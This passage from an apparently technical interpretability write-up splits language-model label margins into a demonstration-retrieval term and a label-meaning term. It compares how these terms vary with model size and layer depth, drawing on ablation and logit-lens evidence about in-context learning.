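| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.87 |
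| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 1.62 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 2.43 |

Both parts grow with model size, but $R$ grows faster. This could explain why Wei and colleagues found that larger models follow flipped labels more readily. The smallest model already uses the demonstrations, but the meaning of the words has an equally strong effect in the opposite direction. In the instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model, $R$ was 7.30 and $P$ was 6.75, so instruction tuning increased both by about the same factor.

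Any two margins can be split exactly into a half-sum and a half-difference, but reading these as separate influences assumes that the demonstrations contribute equally in both versions. Suppose instead that they contribute 3.3 nats when the labels make sense and 2.3 when they don't, and that the words' meaning contributes 2.0. The margins are still 5.3 and 0.3, so the formulas still give $R = 2.8$ and $P = 2.5$, but 0.5 nats of $P$ would come from the model learning sensible pairings more easily.

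The last column of the table gives some reason to suspect such an effect. If demonstrations contributed the same amount whatever the labels were, as Marinescu and colleagues hypothesise, the margin with symbols should equal $R$. It is smaller than $R$ at every model size, and little more than half of $R$ at 4 billion parameters. Gao and Gao found that many more heads help copy a familiar word than an arbitrary symbol, which may explain the difference.

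### Is label meaning a matter for shallow layers?

Gao and Gao conclude that $P$ enters through the late layers and bypasses the circuit that retrieves labels from the demonstrations. The evidence for the bypass is fairly good. Removing the feed-forward blocks, except the late ones already in their circuit, lowered the natural margin by 3.8 nats, compared with 1.1 nats for symbol labels. $R$ was at most about 2.9 nats in the three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, so at least part of the 3.8-nat loss came from $P$, unless the removal reversed the effect of the demonstrations.

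The evidence that $P$ enters late is weaker, because this experiment left the named late blocks in place. Other results show that late heads reduce $P$. In all three models, removing the late heads outside the circuit raised $P$ by about 2 nats. In the Qwen3 family, the heads in the upper half of the model that reduce $P$ had a combined effect of 1.7 nats in the smallest model and 4.0 in the largest. These results don't show where $P$ first arose, because late heads can suppress a preference that arose in any earlier layer or in the late layers themselves.

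The curves from Halawi and colleagues are compatible with a large contribution from later layers, although the two groups studied different models. With wrong demonstrations, GPT-J's middle layers ranked the labels by their ordinary meaning more often than its last layer did, which seems to place the influence of meaning much earlier. But accuracy depends only on which label ranks first. If meaning put the right label 0.1 nats ahead on every query by layer 13, accuracy would be perfect at that layer, even if later layers supplied the other 2.4 nats of a $P$ of 2.5.

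The claim that shallow layers store what the labels mean needs to distinguish representing a meaning from using it. The starting vector of "food" already carries the word's sense, but the effect of that sense on the choice between "food" and "animal" is still changing in the upper half of the model, where some attention heads counteract it while others retrieve labels from the demonstrations. Deep layers therefore do more than choose between labels whose meaning the shallow layers have already processed.

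The paired prompts could show more directly when each influence appears. If $M_l$ is the margin that a lens reads after layer $l$, the same sums give $R$ and $P$ at every depth:

$$R_l = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(M_l^{\text{natural}} + M_l^{\text{exchanged}}\big), \qquad P_l = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(M_l^{\text{natural}} - M_l^{\text{exchanged}}\big).$$

If meaning mattered mainly in shallow layers, $P_l$ would reach most of its final size early and then stay level while $R_l$ grew. If Gao and Gao are right, $P_l$ would still be small halfway through the model. Neither quantity depends on how far the two labels have risen together, so the researcher would also have to record their average score against the rest of the vocabulary.
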